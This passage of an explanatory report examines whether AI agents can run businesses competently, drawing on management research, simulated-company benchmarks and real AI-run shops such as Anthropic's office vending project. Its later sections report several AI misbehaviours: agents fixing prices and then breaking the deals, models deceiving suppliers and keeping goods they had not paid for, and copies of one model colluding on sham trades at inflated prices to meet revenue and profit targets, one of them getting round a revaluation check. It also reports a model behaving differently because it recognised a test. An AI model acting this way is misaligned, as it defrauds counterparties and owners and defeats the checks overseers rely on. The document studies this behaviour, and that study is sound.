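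No official register lists who or what manages a firm. A lamp shop with two employees looks the same in these records whether its manager is an AI or a human. If the AI-run shop has no employees, it is grouped with nearly 30 million freelancers, landlords and part-time sellers. One owner with a hundred AI-run online shops might count as a single firm. When the owner of an existing shop hands its prices, orders and budget to an AI agent, the change does not appear in the entry and exit figures because nothing has opened or closed.

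## Studies of human managers: how high is the bar?

An AI manager competes with the managers firms already have, and many of them are bad at the job. Records of entry and exit don't show how well anyone manages a firm, but economists have been measuring this since the early 2000s.

### How economists score management

The main source is the World Management Survey, in which trained interviewers talk to managers, such as those of factories and shops, by phone for about 45 minutes. In manufacturing, they cover 18 practices in three areas: how the firm monitors its work, how it sets targets, and how it hires and promotes people and deals with poor performers. They score each practice from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and the firm's score is the average.

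*Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (Bloom, Genakos and colleagues, 2012) gives an example of how an interview is used to score management. The interviewer starts with "Tell me how you monitor your production process" and keeps asking for details. A factory scores 1 if it tracks its work haphazardly, with measures that don't show whether it is meeting its goals. It scores 5 if it tracks performance continuously and shows the results to all staff. The managers don't know the interview is scored, and the interviewers know nothing about the firm's performance.

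When a second person listened in and scored the same interview, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When a different interviewer called a second plant manager at the same firm, the correlation was only 0.51. Some of that gap reflects real differences between plants, but a single score is still a rough measure.

The scores also leave out innovation, finance, pricing, marketing and decisions about what to open or close, according to *World Management Survey at 18* (Scur, Sadun and colleagues, 2021). These make up much of the work of running an online shop. The survey covers only firms with at least 50 employees, so it is better evidence about factories and chains than about the small firms where cheap AI management would save the most.

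### The long tail of badly run firms

*Management as a Technology?* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2016) analysed management scores for 11,383 manufacturing firms in 34 countries. American firms had the highest average, followed by those in countries such as Germany, Japan and Sweden. Firms in Southern Europe scored lower, followed by those in Brazil, China and India. Firms in low-income countries, mostly in Africa, had the lowest averages. But a firm's country explained only 13% of the variation in scores, and its industry another 10%. The remaining 77% was between firms in the same country and industry.

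Brazil and India have many firms that score 2 or less, while the United States has few. An AI manager with average skills would therefore beat many of its rivals in India but fewer in the United States. Among private firms, those whose founder is still chief executive have the lowest average scores, perhaps because starting a business takes different skills from running one with more than 100 employees.

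These differences go along with large differences in output. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity produces almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. Bloom and colleagues estimate that management practices account for about 30% of such gaps. For *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* (2019), Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed 35,000 American plants with the Census Bureau. They found that management practices accounted for more than 20%, at least as much as research spending, computers or workers' skills. They also found that 40% of the variation in practices was between plants of the same firm. Many firms evidently know how to run a plant well but don't run all their plants that way. Using copies of one AI manager might avoid this problem.

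Most of the productivity gap, however, has other causes. These may include better products, newer machines, and the pricing and strategy decisions that the survey doesn't cover. A firm run by an AI that only follows good routines could therefore still be much less productive than the best firms.

Bloom and colleagues' stricter estimates are that output rises by about 10% for each standard deviation in the management score, which lets us compare these results with the break-even level. In the lamp shop where management is half of the fixed cost, an AI manager that costs a tenth as much as the human breaks even at 91% of the human's quality. If the human manager is average, an AI manager at that level would score one standard deviation below average, worse than about five firms in six. So on routine practices the bar is quite low, at least against a human manager who doesn't use AI.

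Better management also goes with faster growth. In the 2012 data, firms that scored one point higher (about 1.5 standard deviations) had sales that grew 6.7% a year faster. With that advantage, a group of firms with 1% of a market would need about 69 years to reach half of it. The link between management and growth is only a correlation, and fast-growing firms may find it easier to afford good management.

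### An experiment in Indian textile mills

The best evidence that standard practices cause higher productivity comes from an experiment near Mumbai, reported in *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013). It involved 28 plants owned by 17 family textile firms, which averaged about 270 employees each. The firms were large by Indian standards, but their factory floors were often dirty and their yarn stores disorganised. According to J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, checking and mending faulty cloth took up 19% of the workforce.

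The researchers paid a consulting firm to work with the plants. In the first month, the consultants studied every plant in the experiment and recommended changes from a list of 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories. For the next four months, they helped only the 11 firms randomly assigned to the treatment group make the changes. They then kept measuring both groups.

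The practices were simple. Before the experiment, 93% of the treated plants recorded quality defects, but only 29% looked at the records every day or by type of defect, and none had a standard way to act on them. With the consultants' help, the treated plants adopted another 38% of the practices on the list, compared with 12% for the other plants, which got only the recommendations. Defects fell by about half and output rose by 9.4%. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year, and the researchers estimated the extra profit at $325,000 a year per plant. These numbers are imprecise because the study covered only 17 firms. NBER's *Does Management Matter?* gives a productivity gain of 11% for an earlier version of the study.

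In 2017 the researchers returned to the plants with the same consulting firm. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) reports how many of the 38 practices they found in use.

| Plants | Before | End of the experiment | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With four months of help | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| With recommendations only | 28% | 40% | 32% |

The treated plants had lost about 40% of their improvement, but their lead over the other plants was almost as large as before. Their output per worker was an estimated 35% higher. Plants were more likely to drop a practice if few other firms used it, if the plant manager had left, or if the directors were busy. The treated firms' directors had also copied the practices that worked to their other plants, but few practices had spread to other firms.

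This suggests that an AI could be useful even if it applied only standard good practice. Reading the defect records every morning and listing the worst looms takes persistence more than talent, and an AI agent doesn't leave for another job or get too busy. An agent that raised a mill's productivity by 17% would be worth using even if it cost as much as the manager it replaced.

But the consultants also had to win over the owners. Many directors were sceptical, so the consultants often started with the easiest changes in one part of a factory and moved on once those worked. They spent about 15 days a month at each plant. An AI system can write the same recommendations in minutes, but recommendations alone produced less than a third of the change. In later trials, business owners who got advice from AI also had to decide whether to act on it.

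The experiment also improved firms that kept their human managers, so it supports the case for AI-assisted firms at least as much as the case for AI-run ones. The gain would be much smaller at a typical American plant, which already uses most of these practices.

### How much does the person at the top matter?

Routines are only part of management. *Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2001) followed top managers as they moved between large companies. If investment rises at one company when a manager arrives, and also rises at the next company that hires them, the pattern probably comes from the manager. Bertrand and Schoar found such patterns in investment, finance and organisation, and managers' styles were related to how well their firms performed. But boards don't hire at random, and a company that already plans to expand may pick someone known for expanding.

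Illness among chief executives comes closer to a random test. In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) examined how 12,753 Danish firms fared when their chief executives went into hospital. The absences significantly affected profitability and investment, while absences of other senior executives had no similar effect. The effect was larger in growing firms, family-controlled firms and industries that depend on skilled staff. A weak AI manager would probably do the most damage in these settings. Still, the study compares having a chief executive with briefly having none, so a merely competent substitute might have prevented much of the loss.

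*Inside the Family Firm* (Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2006) tested whether firms do worse when a relative of the departing chief executive takes over, rather than someone from outside the family. Simply comparing the two groups could mislead, because families may keep control of certain kinds of firm. The researchers therefore used the sex of the chief executive's first child. Danish chief executives whose first child was a boy were more likely to hand the firm to a relative, and a first child's sex is random and shouldn't affect profits in any other way. The study found that family successions lowered annual operating profit by at least 4% of the firm's assets, which is $40,000 for a firm with $1 million in assets.

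An AI system that managed as well as an average outside professional could therefore beat many heirs even before counting its lower cost. One common explanation for heirs' weaker performance is that families choose from a very small pool. Other firms choose badly too. In an experiment described by McCormick (2024), people who volunteered to manage did worse than people who were assigned the role, because the volunteers were overconfident. In *Good and Bad CEOs*, Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2024) studied how large companies' share prices moved when chief executives died. They concluded that chief executives are important but that many reduce the value of their companies. Share prices tended to rise when old chief executives died.

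### Tiny gaps in very large firms

By contrast, a theory of executive pay implies that top chief executives differ little in talent. Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier assumed that the most talented chief executives go to the largest companies, where any given percentage improvement is worth the most money. They then inferred differences in talent from pay and company size. In their 2008 estimate, replacing the 250th-best chief executive with the best would raise the company's value by only 0.016%, even though the best earns more than six times as much as the 250th.

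In 2004, a company ranked about 250th was worth $25 billion and paid its chief executive $8.3 million. Raising the company's value by 0.016% would have added $4 million. This can be read as favorable to AI managers, since such a company would lose almost nothing by using a system slightly worse than the best human.

But the saving is also tiny. A year of the chief executive's pay was 0.03% of the company's value, and ten years' pay was a third of a percent. A free AI manager that lowered the company's value by 1% would save $83 million in pay over ten years but lose $250 million in value. In the original lamp shop, the manager's pay is 15% of all costs. The estimate also compares only people at the very top. A merely competent AI would be far below the 250th-best chief executive, so the gap might be much larger than 0.016%.

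How far to trust the estimate depends on whether pay reflects talent. *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, by Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat, checked the theory against later years. From 2007 to 2009, company values fell by 17% and pay by 28%, and over the next two years values rose by 19% and pay by 22%, which fits the theory fairly well. But *Does the Market for CEO Talent Explain Controversial CEO Pay Practices?* finds no evidence that competition for talent explains the overall rise in pay. If executives earn more than they are worth, the real gaps in talent are even smaller than estimated. Jenter and colleagues' results suggest that the gaps are larger, because share prices would hardly react to a chief executive's death if one chief executive were nearly as good as another.

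Either way, low cost is a weak reason to replace the chief executive of a very large company. An AI system would have to make decisions about as good as the human's to get that job, but it could make clearly worse decisions and still get the job of running a small firm.

### Why badly run firms survive

These studies raise a problem for the argument. If competition removes firms with weak managers, there shouldn't be so many badly run firms. And if good human managers haven't driven out bad ones, competent AI managers may not either.

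Some owners don't know that their firms are badly run. World Management Survey interviewers ended each interview by asking managers to rate their own firm's management from 1 to 10. The median answer was 7, and the ratings had no correlation with the survey's scores. In India, owners had never heard of some of the less common practices, such as daily factory meetings, and didn't believe that the familiar ones, such as measuring defects, would raise profits. An owner who thinks the firm is well run has little reason to hand it to an AI.

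Family money also keeps weak firms going. Bloom and colleagues point out that family firms tend to have little debt, so they have to cover wages and materials but not the cost of capital. Suppose a family owns a $1 million factory outright and makes $20,000 a year from it. If they could earn 5% elsewhere, they are giving up $30,000 a year, but the factory covers its bills and can stay open indefinitely. A cheaper AI-run rival would have to turn that $20,000 profit into a loss to force the factory to close.

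The third reason is weak competition. The Indian mills had plenty of rivals, but the better mills couldn't easily expand. Bloom and colleagues blame limits on managers' time. All the directors came from the owning family, so a firm could probably grow only as large as the family could supervise. In an early draft, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2011) also blamed barriers to starting new firms. When the researchers returned in 2017, one of the treated firms was closing because its owner had died without a close male relative to take over and the land was worth more as housing, not because a competitor had beaten it.

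Competition helps better-managed firms grow where markets are freer. In the United States, a management score one standard deviation higher goes with 268 extra employees, compared with 68 in southern Europe. Scur, Ohlmacher and colleagues (2024), in *The International Empirics of Management*, found a similar pattern in 14 countries, with the link between management and firm size strong in Denmark and weak in Pakistan and Russia. But even American firms vary widely in how well they are managed, and the direct effect of competition looks small. When competition in an industry is one standard deviation stronger, the average management score is only 0.06 standard deviations higher.

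### Would AI be different?

AI could remove some of the barriers that have protected badly run firms. A well-run mill couldn't expand without more of its directors' time, but an owner can copy an AI manager. Better human management made existing firms more productive, but AI could also make managers cheap enough for almost anyone to start a competing firm.

AI could also spread good practices between firms, which hardly spread at all in India. Multinationals already carry their practices abroad, and their foreign plants score well in almost every country. A company that sells an AI manager could bring good practices to thousands of unrelated firms, including new ones whose owners know nothing about management.

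No study has tested whether cheap management would be enough to drive out badly run firms, and the effect would vary a lot between markets. The Indian firms had $8.5 million in assets on average, and cheap management doesn't lower the price of equipment such as looms. The owners' reluctance to rely on anyone outside the family might also extend to software. An online shop needs little equipment and no relatives to supervise it, so cheap management removes a larger part of the barrier to new competitors.

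## Simulated companies run by AI agents

Few firms have let an AI system manage them for long, so there is no AI equivalent of the World Management Survey. Researchers have instead built simulated companies, in which an agent can run years of business much faster than in real life. The best agents of late 2026 make money in these simulations and have begun to beat managers that follow fixed rules. Researchers have rarely tested people in the same simulations, so it is mostly unknown how the agents compare with an average human manager.

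### How a simulated company works

In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), a test from Princeton University, an AI agent runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent runs it for up to 500 simulated days. The agent's score is the cash left at the end. If cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run stops.

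The agent has 34 tools. It can set prices, buy advertising, fund research, pay for customer support and negotiate with large customers. It can also read a simulated social media feed and write programs that search the company's records. It can take any number of steps in each simulated week, but at the end of the week it loses its record of them, except for notes it has saved in a file.

Each customer is simulated by a formula that sets the highest price they will pay and the lowest quality they will accept at each price. Suppose a customer wants a quality of at least 50 at $20 a month and at least 70 at $40. If NovaMind's quality is 60, this customer subscribes at $20 but not at $40. The agent can't see these limits and has to infer them from who subscribes and who cancels.

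Many decisions take time to show their effects. Advertising costs money immediately, but the subscriptions it brings in pay it back over months, and poor service leads to cancellations weeks later. Meanwhile, competitors keep improving, so customers expect more. Competitors can copy general improvements to the product more easily than improvements aimed at one group of customers.

Chen and colleagues ran 16 AI models three times each. In their July 2026 results, only three models finished any run with more than the starting $1 million. In their best runs, Claude Fable 5 reached $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 $2.4 million. Sol's other two runs went bankrupt around day 190. Across all the models, 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy.

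None of the models matched the baseline, a fixed set of hand-written business rules, which finished with $15.8 million. The rules keep prices fixed, concentrate advertising and development on a few groups of customers, and adjust capacity to recent use.

This comparison is harsher on the agents than it looks. The researchers tried many versions of the rules in the simulation and reported the best one, whereas no real owner can replay a company's first 500 days until a strategy works. The baseline shows that a simple strategy could have made a lot of money, but an ordinary human manager might not have found it.

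In another way, the scores overstate how well the models did. In their best runs, Opus 4.8 and Sol both finished with plenty of cash but no customers. Opus 4.8 lost all of its customers about halfway through, and Sol had none left by day 420. An owner who wanted to keep trading would not consider that a success. Fable 5 had fewer customers at its peak but kept some until the last week.

The results do support the claim that AI management is cheap. Fable 5's best run cost $265 in model fees. Over 500 days, the lamp shop's $60,000-a-year manager would cost about $82,000, or roughly 300 times as much. Even if a person spent a few hours a week checking the AI's work, the saving would be large.

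### Eight firms in one market

NovaMind's competitors are formulas too, so CEO-Bench can't show what happens when AI-run firms compete with one another. In *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), eight identical firms share a market for 500 days. Each starts with $500,000 in cash and $16,000 of inventory. Customers choose among the firms' products or buy nothing, so firms often take sales from one another. A firm's score is its final cash plus the resale value of its inventory, minus the $516,000 it started with.

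Yan and colleagues tested eight AI models and one rule-based manager. Each run included eight of the nine, and they ran each combination three times, which gave 216 results, 24 for each manager. On average, GPT-6 Astra gained $117,000, GPT-5.6 Sol $98,000 and Qwen 3.8 Max $8,000. The rule-based manager lost an average of $47,000, and the other five models lost more. Sixteen firms went bankrupt, none of them run by the three leading models or the rule-based manager. Another 129 survived but finished with less than they started with.

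These rules were also the best found in a search, this time across 75 simulated markets, so beating them is an achievement. If Astra's firm and the firm run by the rules had each kept all their money in the business, the capital of Astra's firm would have grown about 22% a year faster. If *g* in the replicator equation is set to that difference in growth, AI-run firms would go from 1% of the market to half in about 21 years. But this is Astra's lead over a set of rules, and its lead over human managers could be larger, smaller or negative.

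A firm can earn more by no longer wasting stock, which doesn't affect its rivals, or by taking customers from its rivals, who then earn less. Creative destruction depends on the second kind of gain, because a rival that has lost nothing has no reason to close. To tell the two apart, Yan and colleagues replaced each AI manager with the rules, kept the same random events, and recorded how the results of all eight firms changed. Four of the models show how different the outcomes can be.

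| AI manager | Its own result, compared with the rules | Total effect on its seven rivals | Effect on the whole market |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +$116,000 | +$350,000 | +$467,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +$132,000 | −$221,000 | −$90,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$55,000 | −$518,000 | −$573,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −$327,000 | −$131,000 | −$458,000 |

Astra's rivals did better against it than they would have against the rules. They sold less but cut spending by even more. Sol's rivals lost more in sales than they saved, so Sol's market looks more like creative destruction, although Astra had the higher average score. An AI system could be an excellent manager and still put little pressure on human-run firms.

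DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than the rules and still cost its rivals $518,000. One rival, run by Doubao Seed 1.8, followed DeepSeek's prices and sometimes discounted further. A badly run AI firm could hurt competent rivals in the same way for as long as someone covers its losses, as the over-optimistic investors in Blume and Easley's work might.

Most of these effects are uncertain. Yan and colleagues measured 56 effects of one manager on another, and only four were larger than their usual variation between runs. The simulation also doesn't let new firms join the eight in the market, and much of the argument about AI-run firms depends on new firms entering.

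### Comparisons with people

The clearest comparison with people comes from EnterpriseArena, a simulation that Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) describe in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* The player is the finance chief of a consumer lender with $15 million in cash that has to survive for 132 months. Each month the player can close the books to get accurate accounts, try to raise money, or do nothing. The economy turns bad after about three years, so the firm needs to build up reserves before then. The final score is five times the last year's revenue plus remaining cash, minus $5,000 for every request for information.

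Two finance professionals played the simulation, and both survived all 11 years, averaging $152.2 million. Only 16% of the AI runs survived. The best of the 11 models, Qwen3.5-9B, survived 80% of the time and averaged $78.8 million. This small model did far better than a much larger one from the same family.

The people beat the AI agents largely by sticking to routines. They closed the books in 94% of months, compared with 28% for the best model. GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99% of months and ran out of money after three and a half years on average. These agents lacked the persistence with routines that also helped the Indian textile mills.

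Two people are a small sample, though, and both had far more experience than an average manager, one with more than eight years in company finance and the other with more than 14. The two experts who checked the simulator's accounts had the same amounts of experience, so they may have been the same people and already known how the simulation worked. The AI models date from March 2026 or earlier.

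An earlier comparison, run in 2024 by researchers at the University of Cambridge, had the opposite result. GPT-4o and human players ran a simulated car company. GPT-4o beat the people on most measures, but the simulated board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed the best human players, because it coped badly with sudden shocks such as a collapse in demand. Together, the two studies suggest that AI managers look better than they are when the market is steady, and that a fair test has to include a crisis.

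Early 2026 models were also weak at learning from bad experiences. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), an agent runs a start-up for a year with $200,000 and a fixed staff, choosing which contracts to accept and who should work on them. About a third of the contracts come from dishonest clients, who offer good money and then add so much work that the deadline is almost impossible to meet. Missing a deadline costs the company 35% of the contract's advertised price, on top of the wasted work.

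The agent has to learn from its own failures which clients are dishonest. It can see only its last 20 turns, so it also has to keep notes. In two-thirds of the runs, its notes listed no clients to avoid. Half of the models accepted bad contracts more often than they would have by choosing at random. Dishonest clients accounted for 47% of bankruptcies.

Of the 12 models, five made a profit on average, and three of those finished with more than $1 million. The successful ones concentrated on one or two honest clients. Repeated work for a client builds trust, which can halve the effort required for later contracts.

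### Vending machines and price agreements

The best-known simulated business is a vending machine that Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, introduced in February 2025. At the time, agents often failed when run for long periods. Backlund and Petersson (2025) reported in *Vending-Bench* that every model had runs in which it misread delivery dates, forgot orders or got stuck in a loop from which it rarely recovered. These failures didn't coincide with the model's memory filling up, so more memory alone would not have prevented them.

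The current version is harder, with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. An agent gets $500 and a year to make as much money as it can. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led three well-known models with $8,017, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. By September, GPT-6 Astra was averaging $15,515 on the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*.

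Astra's result is still only a quarter of the roughly $63,000 a year that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn. Andon Labs calculated this figure, which Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* repeats, from what a good strategy would make per day. No person has earned that much, and an average person might well earn less than Astra.

In a multi-agent version, the Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. In a July 2026 contest, which Reece (2026) recounts from a TechCrunch report, all three agents were paying $1.50 for a drink. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14, giving up one cent of its 65-cent margin for a chance to win the other two agents' customers. The agents knew each other only by pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude,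 break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

The argument assumes that more entrants mean lower prices, but AI managers might agree to keep prices high. Human-run rivals could then charge the same and stay open. Sol's behaviour shows why such agreements are fragile, as they are among people. An agreement between copies of one model might last longer, however, since each copy could predict what the others would do.

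Some models collude much more often than others. In June 2026, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* described an Arena contest where Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to propose fixing prices. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8, according to NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*. GPT-5.5 won an Arena contest just by charging less, according to Andon Labs' co-founder in Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*.

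Better behaviour has sometimes gone with lower earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 colluded less than earlier Claude models and didn't deceive people as they had, but also earned less. Competition could then favour less scrupulous models, as Hendrycks fears. But GPT-5.5's win counts against a general rule, as do the results in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). None of those three models colluded, yet GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 on its own, second only to Astra. All three deceived suppliers, though. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for.

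### Real profits and invented ones

In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), firms also trade with each other. Two farms, two roasters and two retailers, each with an AI manager and $7,000 in cash, buy and sell coffee for 90 days. The model under test runs one of the roasters, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five firms.

In the November 2026 results, which include some of the newest models, Sonnet 5.5 earned an average profit of $15,900 and GPT-6 Astra $14,400. Five of the eight models beat a roaster run by fixed rules, which made $3,200. Model fees were $42 per run for Sonnet and $116 for Astra. Over a full year, they would be about $170 and $470, less than the $600 cost of the cheapest manager in the break-even examples.

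Much of Sonnet's lead came from haggling. It offered farmers 15% less than their asking price on average, and paid about $4 a kilo when other models paid $5 to $7. Sugiura and colleagues point out that this gain came mostly at the farmers' expense. As in CEO Arena, a manager's profit is weak evidence of whether the market as a whole is better off. Profit still helps the firm survive, so a cheap manager that haggles well could displace rivals that roast coffee just as efficiently.

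None of the models cheated in these runs. The researchers then told the models running both roasters that the board would replace them unless they reached $20,000 in revenue in 30 days, more than any model had managed without a target. GPT-6 Astra, which ran one of the roasters, proposed that each firm sell the other 30 kilos of coffee at $1,000 a kilo, about 60 times the market price. Both would record $30,000 of revenue, although neither would be any richer.

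The same trick works for profit. In another test, each roaster had to make a profit of $8,000, and two copies of Astra each sold the other a kilo of coffee for $12,000. Each kilo had cost about $7, so both firms recorded a profit of nearly $12,000. Neither recorded a loss on its purchase, because goods in stock count as an asset until the firm sells or uses them. One of the two later protected its profit by turning down real orders from retailers, which it could only have filled by roasting the $12,000 kilo.

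Whether the swap went ahead depended on which model ran the other roaster.

| Model running the other roaster | Revenue target | Profit target | Profit target, with stock revalued at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

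An owner who judges an AI manager by one number is therefore taking a risk, just as with a human manager. Two simple safeguards reduced the problem. Revaluing the stock at market prices at the end made most of the swaps pointless, although in one run Astra got around this by influencing the market price used. Adding a single sentence to the instructions that either forbade fraud or warned of an audit stopped all the trades at inflated prices.

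The swaps are also evidence about coordination. Two copies of Astra agreed on a fraud in every run with a revenue target, while an honest model of a different make stopped it every time. If most firms in an industry used the same model, this check would disappear.

### How far to trust the results

All of the simulated customers follow rules that a programmer wrote. In Vending-Bench, a language model plays the suppliers, and Chen and colleagues warn that the model may reward promises no real supplier would believe. Lying to suppliers could therefore be more profitable in the simulation than in a real business, where suppliers talk to each other and can sue. No regulator fines the agents for fixing prices, and the staff in YC-Bench can't resign. Yan and colleagues left out financing, labour markets and regulation.

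Agents may also recognise that they are being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth on Vending-Bench 2, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元. It remembered the research paper about the test, and treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, so it never got wholesale prices. It might do better with a real vending machine, or it might be just as suspicious of real suppliers.

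CEO-Bench, YC-Bench and CoffeeBench ran each model three times, which is too few to measure how often a manager fails. A model that goes bankrupt 63% of the time still has a 5% chance of surviving three runs in a row. The software around the model also affects the results. When Chen and colleagues ran Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in their makers' own coding programs instead of a simpler set-up, both models took fewer steps and did worse. Chen and colleagues also report on the June 2026 project page that Fable 5 refused some requests and Opus 4.8 sometimes answered in its place.

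In each of these simulations, a single agent runs a whole firm. That is a reasonable test for a shop, but a company with several departments would need many agents to work together. In the 2025 tests that Imas and colleagues cite, adding agents made step-by-step planning much worse. CoffeeBench shows that newer agents can negotiate and keep trading with other firms for 90 days, but its agents don't share a budget, divide up work or report to a common boss. So the simulations are much better evidence about small AI-run firms than about large ones.

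The rankings also go out of date within months. In June, GPT-5.5 was one of the three leading models on CEO-Bench, but its best completed run in the July results ended with only $33,000. Claude Sonnet 5 came eighth out of nine in CEO Arena, and its successor, Sonnet 5.5, won CoffeeBench. Agents have improved just as fast at single jobs. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. An agent that does good freelance work may still be a poor manager, but agents are improving so quickly that the failures in EnterpriseArena and YC-Bench are weak evidence about current models.

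### What a pass would look like

To show that an AI system is merely competent, researchers would need to test it against ordinary managers. They could recruit 50 people who run small firms, pay them by results, and give them and the AI agent an unfamiliar simulated company to run. The simulation should include at least one crisis. The agent would pass if its typical result were about as good as the typical person's, even if the best people did far better.

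It would also have to stay in business about as reliably as they do. A firm with a 1% chance of failing each month has an 85% chance of lasting 500 days, and one with a 3% chance has a 61% chance. Three runs of each are too few to tell the two apart, but 50 of each would usually be enough. At $265 a run, 50 runs of an agent like Fable 5 would cost about $13,000, so the main expense would be paying the people.

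An agent that fell short of this standard could still compete on cost if it reached the break-even level. Researchers could test this directly in a simulation by giving both kinds of manager the same staff and budget and comparing what they produce.

A simulated firm should be scored on more than its final cash. It should end with customers and with accounts an auditor would accept, without having fixed prices or cheated suppliers. The AI should manage this in several kinds of business. Even then, success in a simulation might not carry over to a real market. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that three leading models started 15 real businesses for Andon Labs at the end of November 2026, and all 15 lost money in the first 77 hours.

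## Real businesses run by AI agents

Almost any new business loses money in its first 77 hours, so longer trials are more informative. Since early 2025, AI agents have run office vending machines, a gift shop and a café for months at a time, nearly always in projects by Andon Labs. The vending business at Anthropic eventually stopped losing money in most weeks. The gift shop and the café, which both opened in April 2026, had not made a profit by autumn.

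### Anthropic's office shop

The first of these businesses was a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran it for about a month in spring 2025. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, ordered goods and dealt with customers on Slack, a workplace chat program. Andon Labs restocked the shop for an hourly fee and, without Claudius knowing, also posed as the wholesaler.

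The shop lost money. Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual goods but largely ignored costs. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It offered Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. After one of them pointed this out, it announced that it would stop issuing discount codes, but it resumed within days.

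Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business, but it thought better tools and instructions could fix most of Claudius's mistakes. It also made the "merely competent" argument, that an AI manager doesn't have to be perfect if it can compete with people at a lower cost.

### Seven machines and no real profit

By August 2025 Andon Labs had AI agents running seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, apparently including Anthropic's. The agents used six different models and had more than 500 customers. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), none of them had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly stepped in to help.

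The worst case was a "happy hour" in which an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 sold every item for $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It also sold one customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit. By the agent's own count, it had taken $40 for goods that would cost about $493,000. Someone questioned the sale, and the agent cancelled the orders after asking Andon Labs for guidance. Sonnet 4 was newer than the model that lost money in the first shop, so a better model was not enough to fix the problem.

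Total sales were a little over $14,000, or about $2,000 per machine. If 30% of that is left after paying for stock, each machine earns $600, enough to pay someone $20 an hour for 30 hours. A business this small couldn't afford a professional manager, so an AI manager would mostly replace work the owner does in their spare time.

### What made the office shop better

Anthropic and Andon Labs kept changing the office shop during 2025. By December, when Anthropic published its second report on the shop, *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius had moved to Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. It could see what it had paid for each item, keep records of customers and orders, check prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. A person still had to approve its purchases.

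The business had expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. It was still tiny, with a sales target of $15,000 for one quarter. As in the Indian textile mills, a simple routine helped a lot. One of the most useful changes was a rule that Claudius had to look up the cost and delivery time of a new product before quoting a price or delivery time. Its prices went up and its customers waited longer, but it could honor its quotes.

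The two companies also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent called the chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each refund or credit lost the shop the full value of the sale. The chief executive rejected more than 100 of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses, so an owner should not rely on a second copy of a model to check the first. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started to make money despite its chief executive.

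A third agent, which designed and ordered printed clothing and other branded goods, was more successful, partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's. Many of its products made a decent profit.

The improvement may also be partly due to Anthropic's employees having grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals. New customers were harder on it. When Anthropic let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* test the system, they talked it into giving away its whole stock and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

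### "I don't actually think humans can do much better"

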